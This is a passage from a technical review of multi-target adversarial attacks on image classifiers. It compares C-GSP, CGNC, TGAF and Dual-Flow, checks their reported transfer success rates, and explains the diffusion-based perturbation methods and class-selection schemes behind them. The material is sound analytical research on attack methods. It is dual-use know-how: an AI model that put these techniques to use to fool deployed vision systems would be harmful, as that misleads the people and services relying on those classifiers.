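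The effect of training-set size doesn't suggest that CLIP adds knowledge either. If text supplied information that a generator would otherwise have to extract from the surrogate, CGNC should lose a smaller share of its success rate than C-GSP when trained on fewer images. With a quarter of the ImageNet training set, CGNC's average success rate over six victim models falls from 58.4% to 37.9% and C-GSP's falls from 40.5% to 25.7%, so both keep a little under two thirds of their original rate.

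Fang and colleagues also repeated Yang and colleagues' test, in which classifiers are given enlarged perturbations without the photographs. Three victim classifiers assigned higher confidence to the target class for CGNC's perturbations than for C-GSP's. This suggests that CGNC adds more recognisable features of the target, but the test compared the complete systems, so it can't show that text is responsible.

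### How large is the lead over C-GSP?

Fang and colleagues report an average lead of 10.1 points over C-GSP with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The size of this lead depends heavily on which C-GSP results are correct. The first three columns below use the 1,000 standard test images, and the last two use the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. All rates are in percent.

| Victim model | C-GSP, original figures | C-GSP, as listed for comparison with CGNC | CGNC | C-GSP, 50,000 images | CGNC, 50,000 images |
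|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 66.9 | 46.6 | 59.4 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6 | 36.7 | 48.1 | 36.0 | 46.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 42.5 | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 46.4 (DenseNet-201) | 46.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 65.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 40.0 | 40.0 | 51.3 | 41.9 | 53.4 |
| VGG-16 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 48.5 | 56.3 |
| Average | 51.1 | 42.7 | 52.8 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

Against the original figures, CGNC's lead shrinks to 1.7 points. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it shrinks from 17.9 to 11.4 points.

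The C-GSP figures for Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 may conflict because the teams tested different versions of these classifiers. ShawnXYang recommends testing C-GSP on the models in torchvision, a standard software library, but torchvision includes neither classifier. For Inception-ResNet-v2, the page points to the TensorFlow-Slim library's version. Versions with the same architecture can have different parameters and require differently prepared images, and either difference could change the success rate.

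Later papers don't settle the matter. *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* both list the original C-GSP figures next to CGNC's. *Rethinking* reports that all baselines were reproduced with the official code. Its CGNC figures do look like new measurements, since they differ slightly from the published ones, by no more than 0.1 points in the Inception-v3 comparison. But its C-GSP figures for the six victim models match the original ones exactly, which suggests they were copied.

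The test on 50,000 images is a fairer comparison because Fang and colleagues appear to have measured every result themselves. In that test, CGNC leads C-GSP by 9.8 points with Inception-v3 as the source model and by 19.7 with ResNet-152. But their copy of C-GSP may have been weaker than the original. Its white-box success rate on Inception-v3 was 84.3%, compared with the 93.4% that Yang and colleagues report for the smaller image set. CGNC's white-box rate was about 96% on both sets, so the different images are unlikely to explain C-GSP's lower rate.

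The abstract of the CGNC paper highlights an improvement of 21.46 points for transfer from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, the difference between CGNC's 85.66% and a C-GSP rate of 64.20%. But the 64.20%, like the 46.4% for transfer from Inception-v3, is Yang and colleagues' result for DenseNet-201. Before CGNC, *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks With Pattern Injection* (Feng, 2023) had already mislabelled both numbers as DenseNet-121 results.

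Fang and colleagues' own tests of defences confirm the mismatch. JPEG compression normally weakens an attack. When perturbations from Inception-v3 are tested on DenseNet-121, compression at quality 90 lowers CGNC's success rate from 63.0% to 61.9%, but C-GSP's rate is 53.4% with compression and listed as 46.4% without it.

The error hardly affects the highlighted result. With ResNet-152 as the source model, CGNC leads by 18.5 points when both methods attack DenseNet-201, and by 24.1 points when both attack DenseNet-121 in the larger test. The error matters more with Inception-v3 as the source, where the lead appears to be 16.6 points but is only 8.6 in the larger test, where both methods attack the same model.

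The comparison is fairer without the disputed victims. On the other three, CGNC leads by 6.6 points when the surrogate is Inception-v3 and by 17.9 when it is ResNet-152. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning* also tested both methods on three transformers, a newer type of classifier that Yang and colleagues had not used, and found similar average leads of 7.3 and 18.0 points, respectively. CGNC is therefore very likely the better attack, but how much better depends strongly on the surrogate.

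CGNC also outperforms C-GSP at smaller perturbation budgets. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and ε = 8, CGNC reaches 21.5% on VGG-16 and 45.8% on DenseNet-121, compared with 15.5% and 31.7% for C-GSP.

On classifiers with robust training, CGNC beats C-GSP in all twelve of Fang and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.9 to 20.9 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also tested C-GSP on one of these classifiers, an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. They report rates of 32.2% from Inception-v3 and 29.9% from ResNet-152, whereas Fang and colleagues list 18.0% and 16.0%. CGNC's rates of 22.5% and 26.7% fall between the two sets, so which method does better on this classifier again depends on which C-GSP figures are used.

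All these averages combine targets with very different success rates. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, CGNC succeeds 75.6% of the time for "rock python" but only 46.0% for "barometer", averaged over six victims. That gap is larger than CGNC's average lead over C-GSP, so a different choice of eight targets could change the absolute rates considerably. Fine-tuning CGNC for a single target raises the rates but requires a separate network for each target.

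Newer multi-target generators outperform CGNC. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the same six victims, CGNC averages 52.8%, compared with 68.9% for TGAF, the method proposed in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, and 74.0% for Chen and colleagues' Dual-Flow. Both newer methods use diffusion models. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning* also reports that CGNC's perturbations for "barometer" lack the pointer and scale markings, and attributes this to target codes that contain no spatial information. This explanation is plausible because CGNC supplies the same numbers at every position, so the code identifies the barometer but not where its pointer should go.

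## Using diffusion models to represent the target and to make the perturbation

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In training, it learns to predict the random noise that has been mixed into pictures. A flow model treats the same process as motion. Its network, v(x, t), gives the velocity of every value in the image x at time t, where t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is pure noise. Following the velocities forwards turns a picture into noise, and following them backwards turns noise into a picture. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, also takes a text prompt, such as "a barometer". It works on a latent, a compressed version of the picture, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

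The TGAF attack takes a latent from Stable Diffusion as the target code and passes it to the usual kind of generator, while the Dual-Flow attack uses Stable Diffusion itself as the generator.

### A latent as the target code

C-GSP and CGNC supply the same target code at every position of the image. TGAF, which the preprint of *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* calls 2D-TGAF, uses a code that varies from place to place. For the target "barometer", it works as follows:

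1. Stable Diffusion 2 receives the prompt "Photo of barometer", followed by a short description, and produces a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 values. TGAF never decodes this into pixels.
2. An image encoder shrinks the photograph to a feature map with a quarter of its height and width.
3. A convolution and a pooling layer bring the latent to the same height and width.
4. A fusion stage combines the latent with the feature map.
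5. A decoder enlarges the result to full size, and ε · tanh keeps it within the budget.

TGAF runs the diffusion model only once per class, before training, and saves the latents to disk. An attack therefore involves no diffusion steps, and every attack towards "barometer" uses the same latent, whatever the photograph.

The first of the fusion stage's two parts stacks the latent on the feature map and mixes the channels with a convolution. In C-GSP, the equivalent step adds a constant b(c) to each channel. With a latent, the added term becomes b(c, p), which also depends on the position p.

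The second part is a transformer block. Its self-attention layer lets each position in the photograph's features draw on all the others, and its cross-attention layer lets each position draw on the latent. CGNC's cross-attention has only one key, so its attention weights are always 1. Here the latent provides a key for each of its positions, so the top and bottom of the photograph can draw on different parts of the barometer.

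### Does transfer depend on complete and plentiful features?

The TGAF paper argues that transfer depends on how complete the target features in the perturbation are (their quality) and how much of the image they occupy (their quantity). Classifiers attend to different parts of an object, so if the target class is "barometer", a perturbation that lacks the pointer may fail on a victim model that relies on it. Features spread over a larger area are more likely to fall in the regions a given victim uses. This fits the finding of Zeng and colleagues that the surrogate's and victim's attention overlap little.

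There is little direct evidence. In one demonstration, ResNet-152 correctly classified a photograph of a trench coat with a confidence of 1.0. After the researchers masked the coat's buttons, it gave "lab coat" 0.80 and "trench coat" 0.15. In another, adding more sea lions to a picture raised the confidence in "sea lion" from 0.87 to 0.99. Both are single examples on a single classifier, and neither involves transfer. They show that details and repetition affect a classification, which is uncontroversial.

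The 2026 version of *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* adds measurements on 1,000 images. It measures quality as the cosine similarity between each perturbation's features and the average features of real images of the target class, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. C-GSP, CGNC and TGAF all score between 0.61 and 0.67, although their success rates differ widely. It measures quantity as the share of the image that receives high attention. The systems also differ in architecture and training, so these comparisons can't isolate either property as the cause of better transfer.

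*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for a related claim about attacks that generate whole images. The proof assumes that as the image content becomes more closely related to the target, an ideal classifier's margin between the target and the next most likely class never shrinks. It also assumes that real classifiers' expected deviation from the ideal one has a fixed upper bound. The first assumption is close to what TGAF's developers would need to establish.

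A proper test would vary the completeness or amount of target features, hold the rest of the method fixed, and measure transfer. TGAF's ablations come closest to this.

### Masking, fusion and the latent

TGAF's training includes a masking step meant to increase the quantity of target features in the perturbation. It divides each perturbation into a 3 × 3 grid of unequal blocks, sets two randomly chosen blocks to zero, and adds the rest to the photograph. On average, the surrogate receives seven ninths of the perturbation. A generator that put its only barometer in one corner would fail whenever the mask covered that corner, so training favours perturbations that still work when part of them is missing. The actual attack uses the full perturbation.

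CGNC also uses masking, with blocks of fixed size, but Fang and colleagues apply it only when they fine-tune the generator for a single target, whereas TGAF masks throughout its multi-target training.

The table gives targeted success rates in percent, averaged over six victim models. The victims are the usual Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, GoogLeNet and VGG classifiers, excluding the surrogate. A dash marks an unreported combination.

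| Version | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Full TGAF | 68.9 | 64.3 |
| CLIP vector in place of the latent | 62.7 | 59.9 |
| CGNC's masking scheme | 59.7 | – |
| No masking | – | 60.0 |
| No convolutional fusion | – | 61.6 |
| No transformer fusion | – | 52.2 |
| CGNC, for comparison | 52.8 | 58.4 |

Masking seems to matter about as much as the latent, the spatial code that gives the method its name. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, removing either one lowers the success rate by a little over 4 points. With Inception-v3, replacing the latent lowers it by 6.3 points and replacing the masking scheme lowers it by 9.2. This comparison is less fair because it tests one masking scheme against another, and a bad scheme can be worse than none. With ResNet-152, a 2 × 2 grid, which removed half of the perturbation on average, gave a success rate of 56.9%, compared with 60.0%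 without masking and 63.5% with a 4 × 4 grid.

Masking helps more against transformers. With ResNet-152 again as the surrogate, it raises the average success rate across three transformer victims from 39.5% to 48.6%. This fits the argument about quantity reasonably well, since transformers differ more from the surrogate and may attend to different regions.

The transformer block matters far more than either. Without it, TGAF loses 12.1 points and falls below CGNC. This ablation removes cross-attention to the latent, self-attention and a layer that reweights the channels all at once, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from cross-attention. The version with a CLIP vector keeps the block and loses only about a third as much. If that version copies the vector to every position, as CGNC does, all the keys are identical and cross-attention again adds the same constant everywhere.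 Most of the block's benefit would then come from how it processes the photograph's features rather than from the layout of the barometer.

The latent's own contribution is also hard to interpret. The latent differs from a CLIP embedding in size (16,384 values compared with 512), content and layout. As with CGNC, no control uses random numbers for each class instead. The body of the 2026 version drops the comparison with CLIP and reports the tests of the fusion stage instead.

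With a CLIP vector in place of the latent, TGAF still beats CGNC by 9.9 points when Inception-v3 is the source model, so well over half of its lead there doesn't depend on the latent.

### Dual-Flow's two flows

Dual-Flow uses the diffusion model at attack time. It specifies the target class only with text, using the same prompt as CGNC, "a photo of a {class}". CGNC's generator has to learn from the surrogate what each prompt's embedding represents, whereas Dual-Flow's Stable Diffusion model can already generate an image of a barometer, for example, from the prompt.

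Chen and colleagues first move the photograph part of the way towards noise, then bring it back by a different route. The forward flow uses the original model with an empty prompt:

x(t + δ) = x(t) + δ · v_φ( x(t), t, no prompt )

It starts from the photograph at t = 0 and stops at t = 0.25 after six steps, so δ is about 0.042. The reverse flow then takes six steps back to t = 0, using a modified network and the target class c:

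x(t − δ) = x(t) − δ · v_θ( x(t), t, c )

If the reverse flow used the original network with no prompt, it would roughly retrace the path and return the photograph. Training changes the return path so that it ends at an image the surrogate classifies as a barometer. This image keeps the photograph's general layout and colours but looks much more like the target.

The modified network starts as a copy of the original. Training freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them using a technique called LoRA. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. This product has rank 16 here, so the correction has far fewer parameters than W. Hugging Face's *LoRA Weights for Dual-Flow* lists Stable Diffusion v1.5 as the base model and provides one multi-target correction for each surrogate.

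### Cascading training

Ordinary diffusion training picks a random time t, adds the corresponding amount of noise to a real picture and trains the network on the result. This would be a poor way to train the reverse flow, because once the flow starts pushing a fox towards a barometer, its intermediate images no longer resemble a fox with noise added. At attack time, the network would receive inputs unlike those it was trained on.

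Chen and colleagues' solution, which they call cascading distribution shift training, is to train along the path that the attack will actually follow. For each photograph and target class, they run the forward flow to t = 0.25 and then repeat the following at each of the six reverse steps:

1. The network predicts a velocity for the current image.
2. A single jump, x(t) − t · v_θ, gives an estimate of the final image.
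3. The training procedure clips this estimate to within ε of the photograph and passes it to the surrogate.
4. The cross-entropy loss for the target class gives a gradient, and the optimiser updates the LoRA weights.
5. The image moves one ordinary step along the reverse flow, and the result becomes the input for the next round.

Later steps therefore train on images that earlier steps have already altered.

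The experiments strongly support this choice. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow has an average success rate of 70.8% over the six victim models. A variant trained on images with noise added at a random time reaches 33.0% at best. Its success rate also falls quickly as the number of reverse steps at attack time rises, as one would expect if each step took the image further from what the network had trained on. Another variant still trains along the reverse path but adds random noise to reach t = 0.25, and it reaches only 46.0%, so the deterministic forward flow matters too.

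Chen and colleagues also prove that an update at one step either lowers the loss at the next step or leaves it unchanged. The proof assumes the steps are small enough that the gradients at neighbouring steps are nearly the same. It concerns only the surrogate's loss, so it helps explain why training works but doesn't cover transfer to other classifiers.

### Budget and cost

Dual-Flow enforces the perturbation budget by clipping. The reverse flow can change the image by any amount, and the last operation brings each pixel value back to within 16 of the original. During training, values outside this range contribute no gradient. C-GSP uses tanh to avoid this problem, but the missing gradient does little visible harm in Dual-Flow. Chen and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the reverse flow close to the original path, and the average success rate fell from 70.8% to 56.1%. Letting the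 network change the image freely and then clipping the result evidently works better than restricting the flow itself.

An attack takes six network evaluations in each direction, plus an encoding and a decoding pass because Stable Diffusion works on latents. Chen and colleagues give no time per image. Twelve evaluations are few for image generation, for which *TwinFlow* (2025) gives a usual range of 40 to 100. They still require much more computation than the single pass of C-GSP, CGNC or TGAF, and Stable Diffusion is a far larger network than those generators.

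Dual-Flow trains on far fewer images than TGAF. It trains for 50,000 steps with eight images each, or about 400,000 images in total, while TGAF goes through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images ten times. The knowledge already in Stable Diffusion probably explains much of this difference, although each Dual-Flow image also requires six rounds of training.

### Results on the same victims

The next table compares the three methods on the eight standard targets, with rates in percent and white-box results in brackets.

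| Model under test | CGNC, from Inception-v3 | TGAF, from Inception-v3 | Dual-Flow, from Inception-v3 | CGNC, from ResNet-152 | TGAF, from ResNet-152 | Dual-Flow, from ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | (96.0) | (98.2) | (90.1) | 53.4 | 62.6 | 69.6 |
| Inception-v4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 51.5 | 62.4 | 71.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 48.1 | 63.2 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 44.0 | 56.1 |
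| ResNet-152 | 42.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | (95.9) | (97.8) | (92.4) |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.0 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 87.9 | 85.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 51.3 | 66.9 | 73.0 | 62.2 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| VGG-16 | 52.5 | 70.6 | 67.1 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 67.6 |
| Average over victims | 52.8 | 68.9 | 74.0 | 58.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 |

Neither team tested the other's method, so comparing TGAF with Dual-Flow means using results from separate papers. This comparison is more reliable than most of its kind because the two papers' figures for CGNC agree to within 0.1 points.

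Dual-Flow transfers better than CGNC, by 21.2 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 12.4 with ResNet-152. On the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images, the leads are 18.9 and 12.1 points. TGAF beats Dual-Flow in only two of the twelve transfer tests, from Inception-v3 to VGG-16 and from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121. Dual-Flow is weaker than both CGNC and TGAF on the surrogates, which suggests that its perturbations rely less on quirks of the surrogate.

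Chen and colleagues also repeated the test in which classifiers see only the perturbations. With Inception-v3 as the source model, six victim models gave the target class an average score of 72.0% for Dual-Flow's perturbations and 13.8% for CGNC's. Dual-Flow's target features are more recognisable, and its perturbations also transfer much better. This is much stronger evidence than the trench coat that complete target features improve transfer, although it compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of the features.

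DenseNet-121 is an exception. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it classifies 80.4% of Dual-Flow's isolated perturbations as the target, against 39.1% of CGNC's, yet the two attacks succeed equally often on it. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 have similar architectures, so CGNC perturbations that exploit quirks of the first probably also work on the second. Complete features may therefore matter most when the victim is unlike the surrogate. Dual-Flow's largest gain, 34.6 points, is consistent with this, as it comes from transferring attacks from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152.

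Diffusion models also improve attacks on robustly trained classifiers. With Inception-v3 as the source model, the average success rate across six such classifiers is 28.6% for CGNC, 45.5% for TGAF and 62.8% for Dual-Flow. (Chen and colleagues print 62.28% for Dual-Flow, but their six rates average 62.78%.) With ResNet-152 as the source model, the averages are 51.1%, 56.7% and 66.9%, respectively.

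A defender can use a diffusion model as well. DiffPure adds noise to an incoming image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which tends to remove the perturbation too. It cut TGAF's success rate below 1% on all ten classifiers tested, including the surrogate. TGAF's developers point out that the purified image may still get a wrong label, because DiffPure also damages the image itself. Chen and colleagues tested Dual-Flow against JPEG compression and smoothing, but not against this kind of purification.

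### Generators from 2026

The published version of TGAF dates from 2026, but its averages remain below those of Dual-Flow, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. The published TGAF paper also adds tests on three transformers, where TGAF averages 46.3% from Inception-v3 and 48.6% from ResNet-152, compared with 35.1% and 44.8% for CGNC.

The same paper also compares TGAF with an iterative attack, the block attack of Zeng and colleagues, again combined with clean feature mixup. On the six standard victims, the block attack averages 42.4% from Inception-v3 and 54.7% from ResNet-152, well behind TGAF. Newer generators have therefore regained the lead with these two surrogates, but the comparison does not include ResNet-50, the surrogate with which the block attack had beaten older generators.

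Other recent attacks resemble these generators but solve different problems. *AdvFM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) also alters the velocities of a flow model, but its attack is unrestricted, so its results are not comparable with success rates at ε = 16. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the class name with a written instruction. A language model converts the instruction into a single vector, and a generator turns this vector and random noise into a perturbation without using the photograph. *DarkLLM* trains the attack mainly against CLIP and the segmentation model SAM. The generator's cross-attention layers have one key, like CGNC's, so they also add the same vector at every position.

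## How many classes one generator can serve

*Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* reports results for only eight target classes, as do Chen and colleagues for Dual-Flow, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. All the classes a generator serves share its weights, so the success rate for one class, such as "viaduct", may fall when the generator also has to serve 49, 199 or 999 others.

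Such a fall has three plausible causes. The generator may have too few parameters to store so many target patterns. Similar classes may interfere, so that an update that improves the perturbations for "red fox" worsens those for "grey fox". Or each class may get less training. Each step draws its targets at random, so going from 8 classes to 200 leaves each class with one twenty-fifth of the examples unless training runs longer.

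Each explanation calls for a different experiment:

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Too few parameters | Size of the generator | Target classes, training per class |
| Interference | Whether the other classes resemble the tested one | The tested class, number of classes, generator, training |
| Too little training per class | Length of training | Target classes, generator, images |

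Most published experiments change several of these at once.

### What happens as targets are added

Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP with different numbers of targets and plotted its success rate on Inception-v3 and VGG-16. The attack worked well up to a moderate number of targets, and then its success rate fell. They attribute the decline to the limited capacity of a single generator, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute it to poor convergence of the loss. Poor convergence could just as well come from interference or short training.

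MAN provides some evidence against a simple shortage of parameters as the explanation. Han and colleagues trained one version for all 1,000 classes and others for a single fixed target each. The table compares their results, in percent, on the surrogate and on a victim from the same family (VGG-19 for the surrogate VGG-16, ResNet-101 for ResNet-152).

| Surrogate and version | Surrogate, 1 target | Surrogate, 1,000 targets | Victim, 1 target | Victim, 1,000 targets |
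|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, concatenation | 99.9 | 99.2 | 85.8 | 66.8 |
| VGG-16, recalibration | 99.9 | 99.1 | 71.8 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-152, concatenation | 99.7 | 98.1 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| ResNet-152, recalibration | 99.7 | 98.2 | 77.6 | 49.7 |

White-box success falls by less than two points, so MAN has enough capacity for all 1,000 attacks on its surrogate. Transfer falls by 18 to 28 points in three of the four cases. If MAN has too few parameters, the shortage seems to affect the features that transfer, not the ability to fool the surrogate. That would make sense, because exploiting a quirk of one classifier probably takes less capacity than drawing a recognisable object such as a viaduct. But the single-target figures depend on which class was the target, and transfer rises in the fourth case.

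### Dividing the classes with a determinant

Yang and colleagues split the 1,000 classes into 20 sets of 50 and train one generator for each set. They want the classes in each set to differ as much as possible, so they need a measure of how diverse a set is.

They start from the surrogate's last layer, which has one weight vector per class. The layer scores an image for "viaduct" by multiplying the image's features by the viaduct vector, so classes that depend on the same features have similar vectors. A kernel matrix L then records the similarity of every pair of classes. With the usual radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which they use, its entries are

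L_ij = exp( −‖d_i − d_j‖² / 2σ² )

where d_i is the weight vector of class i, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. An entry is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones.

A determinantal point process is a way of drawing random subsets that favours diverse ones. In the version used here, all subsets have the same size, and the probability of drawing a subset Y is

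P(Y) ∝ det(L_Y)

where L_Y contains only the rows and columns of L for the classes in Y. The determinant equals the squared volume of a box whose edges are vectors with these similarities as inner products. If two classes are similar, their edges are nearly parallel and the box is almost flat, so its volume is small.

Suppose the procedure has to pick two of three classes, "red fox", "grey fox" and "viaduct". Let σ = 1, and let the two fox vectors be 0.5 apart and the viaduct vector be 2 away from both. The similarity is then exp(−0.125) = 0.882 between the two foxes and exp(−2) = 0.135 between either fox and the viaduct. For two classes with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s².

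| Pair | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red fox, grey fox | 1 − 0.882² = 0.22 | 10% |
| Red fox, viaduct | 1 − 0.135² = 0.98 | 45% |
| Grey fox, viaduct | 1 − 0.135² = 0.98 | 45% |

A uniform draw would pick both foxes a third of the time. The sampler builds the set one class at a time, and after each choice it removes the direction of the chosen class from consideration. If it picks the red fox first, it picks the viaduct next with probability 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.22), or about 82%.

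Yang and colleagues repeat the draw until they have all 20 sets. This can't keep similar classes apart entirely, because about 120 of the ImageNet classes are dog breeds, an average of six per set however they are divided. To give 20 separate sets, each draw must use only the classes still left, so the last set is just the 50 that remain. The result also depends on σ, for which the paper gives no value. If σ is very small, all similarities are close to 0, every determinant is close to 1, and the procedure amounts to a random draw.

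### The 1,000-target test

Yang and colleagues tested the 20 generators in the setting of the 2017 contest, with random targets from all 1,000 classes and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Success rates ranged from 22.9% to 37.4% over six victim models, while no iterative attack exceeded 4.7% on any of them. The next table compares these results with those for the eight standard targets, for both C-GSP and the Logit attack, which had the highest success rate on any single victim among the iterative attacks in the 1,000-target test.

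| Victim model | C-GSP, 8 targets | C-GSP, 1,000 targets | Logit, 8 targets | Logit, 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 66.9 | 35.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6 | 37.4 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.6 | 25.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 46.4 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 40.0 | 22.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| VGG-16 | 45.0 | 26.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 51.1 | 29.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

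C-GSP loses 22 points when each generator serves 50 classes instead of 8, but the extra classes per generator may not explain the loss. The Logit attack also does worse with 1,000 targets, although it has no generator for them to share. C-GSP keeps 57% of its average success rate, the Logit attack keeps 62%, and three other iterative attacks in the same comparison keep between 55% and 70%.

The eight standard targets are probably easier than a random ImageNet class, so much of C-GSP's drop in success rate may be unrelated to sharing one generator among more classes. The iterative attacks are only a rough control, because their success rates are so low that a few images can shift them noticeably. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat the difference between the two C-GSP columns as the effect of adding classes.

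Sun and colleagues varied the number of known classes from 10 to 500 when testing GAKer, a generator that takes an example image as its target code. They always measured success on the same ten known classes, so the difficulty of the targets stayed constant. They chose 200 classes because adding more increased the resources needed for training without significantly improving performance.

### Up to 200 classes per generator

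Fang and colleagues compared CGNC with C-GSP at up to 200 targets per generator. Both became less successful as targets were added, but CGNC declined more gradually with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. With ResNet-152 and 200 targets, CGNC led by 14.71 points. With eight targets, it led by 17.9 points using Fang and colleagues' figures for C-GSP and by 11.4 using the original figures, so its advantage seems to persist with more classes but does not clearly grow.

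They also argue that five CGNC generators with 200 targets each can cover ImageNet about as well as 20 C-GSP generators with 50 each, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. This would be a real saving. Sun and colleagues' timings imply about 74 hours on one graphics card to train C-GSP for 200 classes, or 370 hours for five such generators. Twenty generators trained for equally long would take 1,480 hours. (CGNC's own training time may differ from C-GSP's.)

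The claim is plausible, but Fang and colleagues give no success rates for five generators covering all 1,000 classes. The claim appears to rest on comparing CGNC's curve at 200 targets with C-GSP's at 50. For it to hold, the other four sets of 200 would have to be about as easy as the one tested. The comparison also uses Inception-v3, the surrogate for which the two papers' averages for C-GSP differ most.

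The number of classes is clearly not the only thing that matters at this scale. Sun and colleagues trained C-GSP, ESMA and GAKer on the same 200 classes. Averaged over the seven victim models in each test, their rates for known classes give:

| Surrogate | C-GSP | ESMA | GAKer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.6% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 29.8% | 24.5% | 44.9% |
| VGG-19 | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.0% |

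The choice of generator changes the average by about 21 points when ResNet-50 is the surrogate, but makes almost no difference with VGG-19, where all three generators do badly. C-GSP's white-box rates are between 87% and 90% for all three surrogates, which again suggests that it can learn 200 targets on the surrogate itself.

### Are dissimilar classes easier to combine, or just easier?

To test for interference between classes, Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP on a set of classes with similar weight vectors and on a diverse set chosen by the determinantal process. With the similar set, the loss converged less well and the perturbations transferred less well. They conclude that similar target codes disturb one another during training.

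Sun and colleagues used a simpler method to select classes. They represent each class by the average features of its images, start from a random class, and repeatedly add the class with the lowest average cosine similarity to those already chosen. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised the success rate for known classes on ResNet-152 by 16.52 points over a random choice. They repeated the experiment with different starting classes, so the choice of starting class is unlikely to explain the gain.

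But in both experiments, changing the set also changed the classes being tested. A class chosen because it is unlike the others may be an easy target even for a generator that serves only that class. The 1,000 classes include close relatives of "red fox", so a victim model may label a slightly imperfect red fox perturbation "grey fox", whether or not the generator trained on grey foxes. Selecting dissimilar classes probably favours those with fewer close relatives, which would raise the success rate without any change in interference.

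A better test would keep "red fox" as the target and train one generator on it alongside other foxes and another on it alongside bridges and barometers. Another option would be to divide all 1,000 classes twice, once at random and once with the determinantal process. Every class would count in both averages, so differences in difficulty between classes would cancel out. Yang and colleagues report only the determinantal division, so it's unclear how much that method contributes to their 1,000-target result.

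The greedy method can also pick a near-copy of a class already in the set, which selecting by the determinant avoids. Suppose the set holds 100 classes with no similarity to one another. A near-copy of one of them, with a similarity of 0.99 to that class and 0 to the rest, has an average similarity of about 0.01. A class with a similarity of 0.05 to all 100 has an average of 0.05, so the greedy method picks the near-copy. Adding the near-copy would multiply the determinant by only 0.02, compared with 0.75 for the other class.

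### Less training for each class

CGNC normally trains for ten passes over ImageNet's 1.2 million images, so with eight targets, each target gets about 1.5 million examples. With 200 targets, each would get 60,000, and Fang and colleagues do not mention training longer for the larger sets of targets.

Their eight-target test of smaller training sets suggests how much this might lower the success rate. With a quarter of the images, CGNC's average fell from 58.4% to 37.9%. If the number of passes stayed at ten, a quarter of the images also meant a quarter of the training steps, so each target would have had as many examples as in a full-length run with 32 targets. Some of the loss may come from the smaller variety of images, but the rate was still rising at the full amount of training, up from 51.2% with three quarters of the images.

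Training beyond that amount helps less. Fang and colleagues took the trained eight-target generator and trained it for five more passes on one target at a time, which gave that target about five times as many examples in total. The average success rate rose by only 4.0 points with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 7.6 with Inception-v3, and it fell for three and two of the eight targets, respectively. They attribute the falls to overfitting, in which the perturbation concentrates on particular regions of the image. The extra training also devoted all the generator's weights to one class, so the gains are not due to longer training alone.

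Together, the two results make short training a plausible cause of the decline at 200 targets, where each class gets far fewer examples than in any of these runs. Training a 200-target generator 25 times longer would show whether it is the cause, but would take a lot of compute.

### Larger generators

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak transfer of earlier multi-target generators to limited model capacity, and they built Dual-Flow on a much larger network. One of their results fits this explanation, since a network with spare capacity should gain less from specialising. Further training on a single target, with part of each perturbation masked, raises Dual-Flow's average success rate by less than three points, as calculated from its rates on the individual victim models. The same kind of fine-tuning raises CGNC's by 10.4 to 17.2 points. But Dual-Flow also differs from CGNC in its pretraining,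 its loss and its use of many steps per image, and it gets less extra training per target. Eight targets also barely test either network's capacity.

Nobody appears to have trained a small and a large version of the same generator on the same few hundred classes. Yang and colleagues replaced their generator with BigGAN, an image-generation network, but it performed very badly even on the surrogate model, so their attempt is weak evidence about the effect of capacity.

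The bottleneck might also be the target code rather than the whole network. C-GSP's 16-number code lets the generator set each class's channel constants independently when there are eight targets, but with 200, those constants all have to be combinations of the same 16 patterns. CGNC's decoder also receives the full text embedding, which might be why it works better with more targets. Widening C-GSP's code from 16 to 512 numbers would test this while leaving the rest of the generator almost unchanged.

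## What is lost compared with one generator per class

A generator that serves only "viaduct" can devote all its parameters and training to that class, so it ought to beat a shared generator there. Its lead, averaged over all the target classes, is the cost of sharing:

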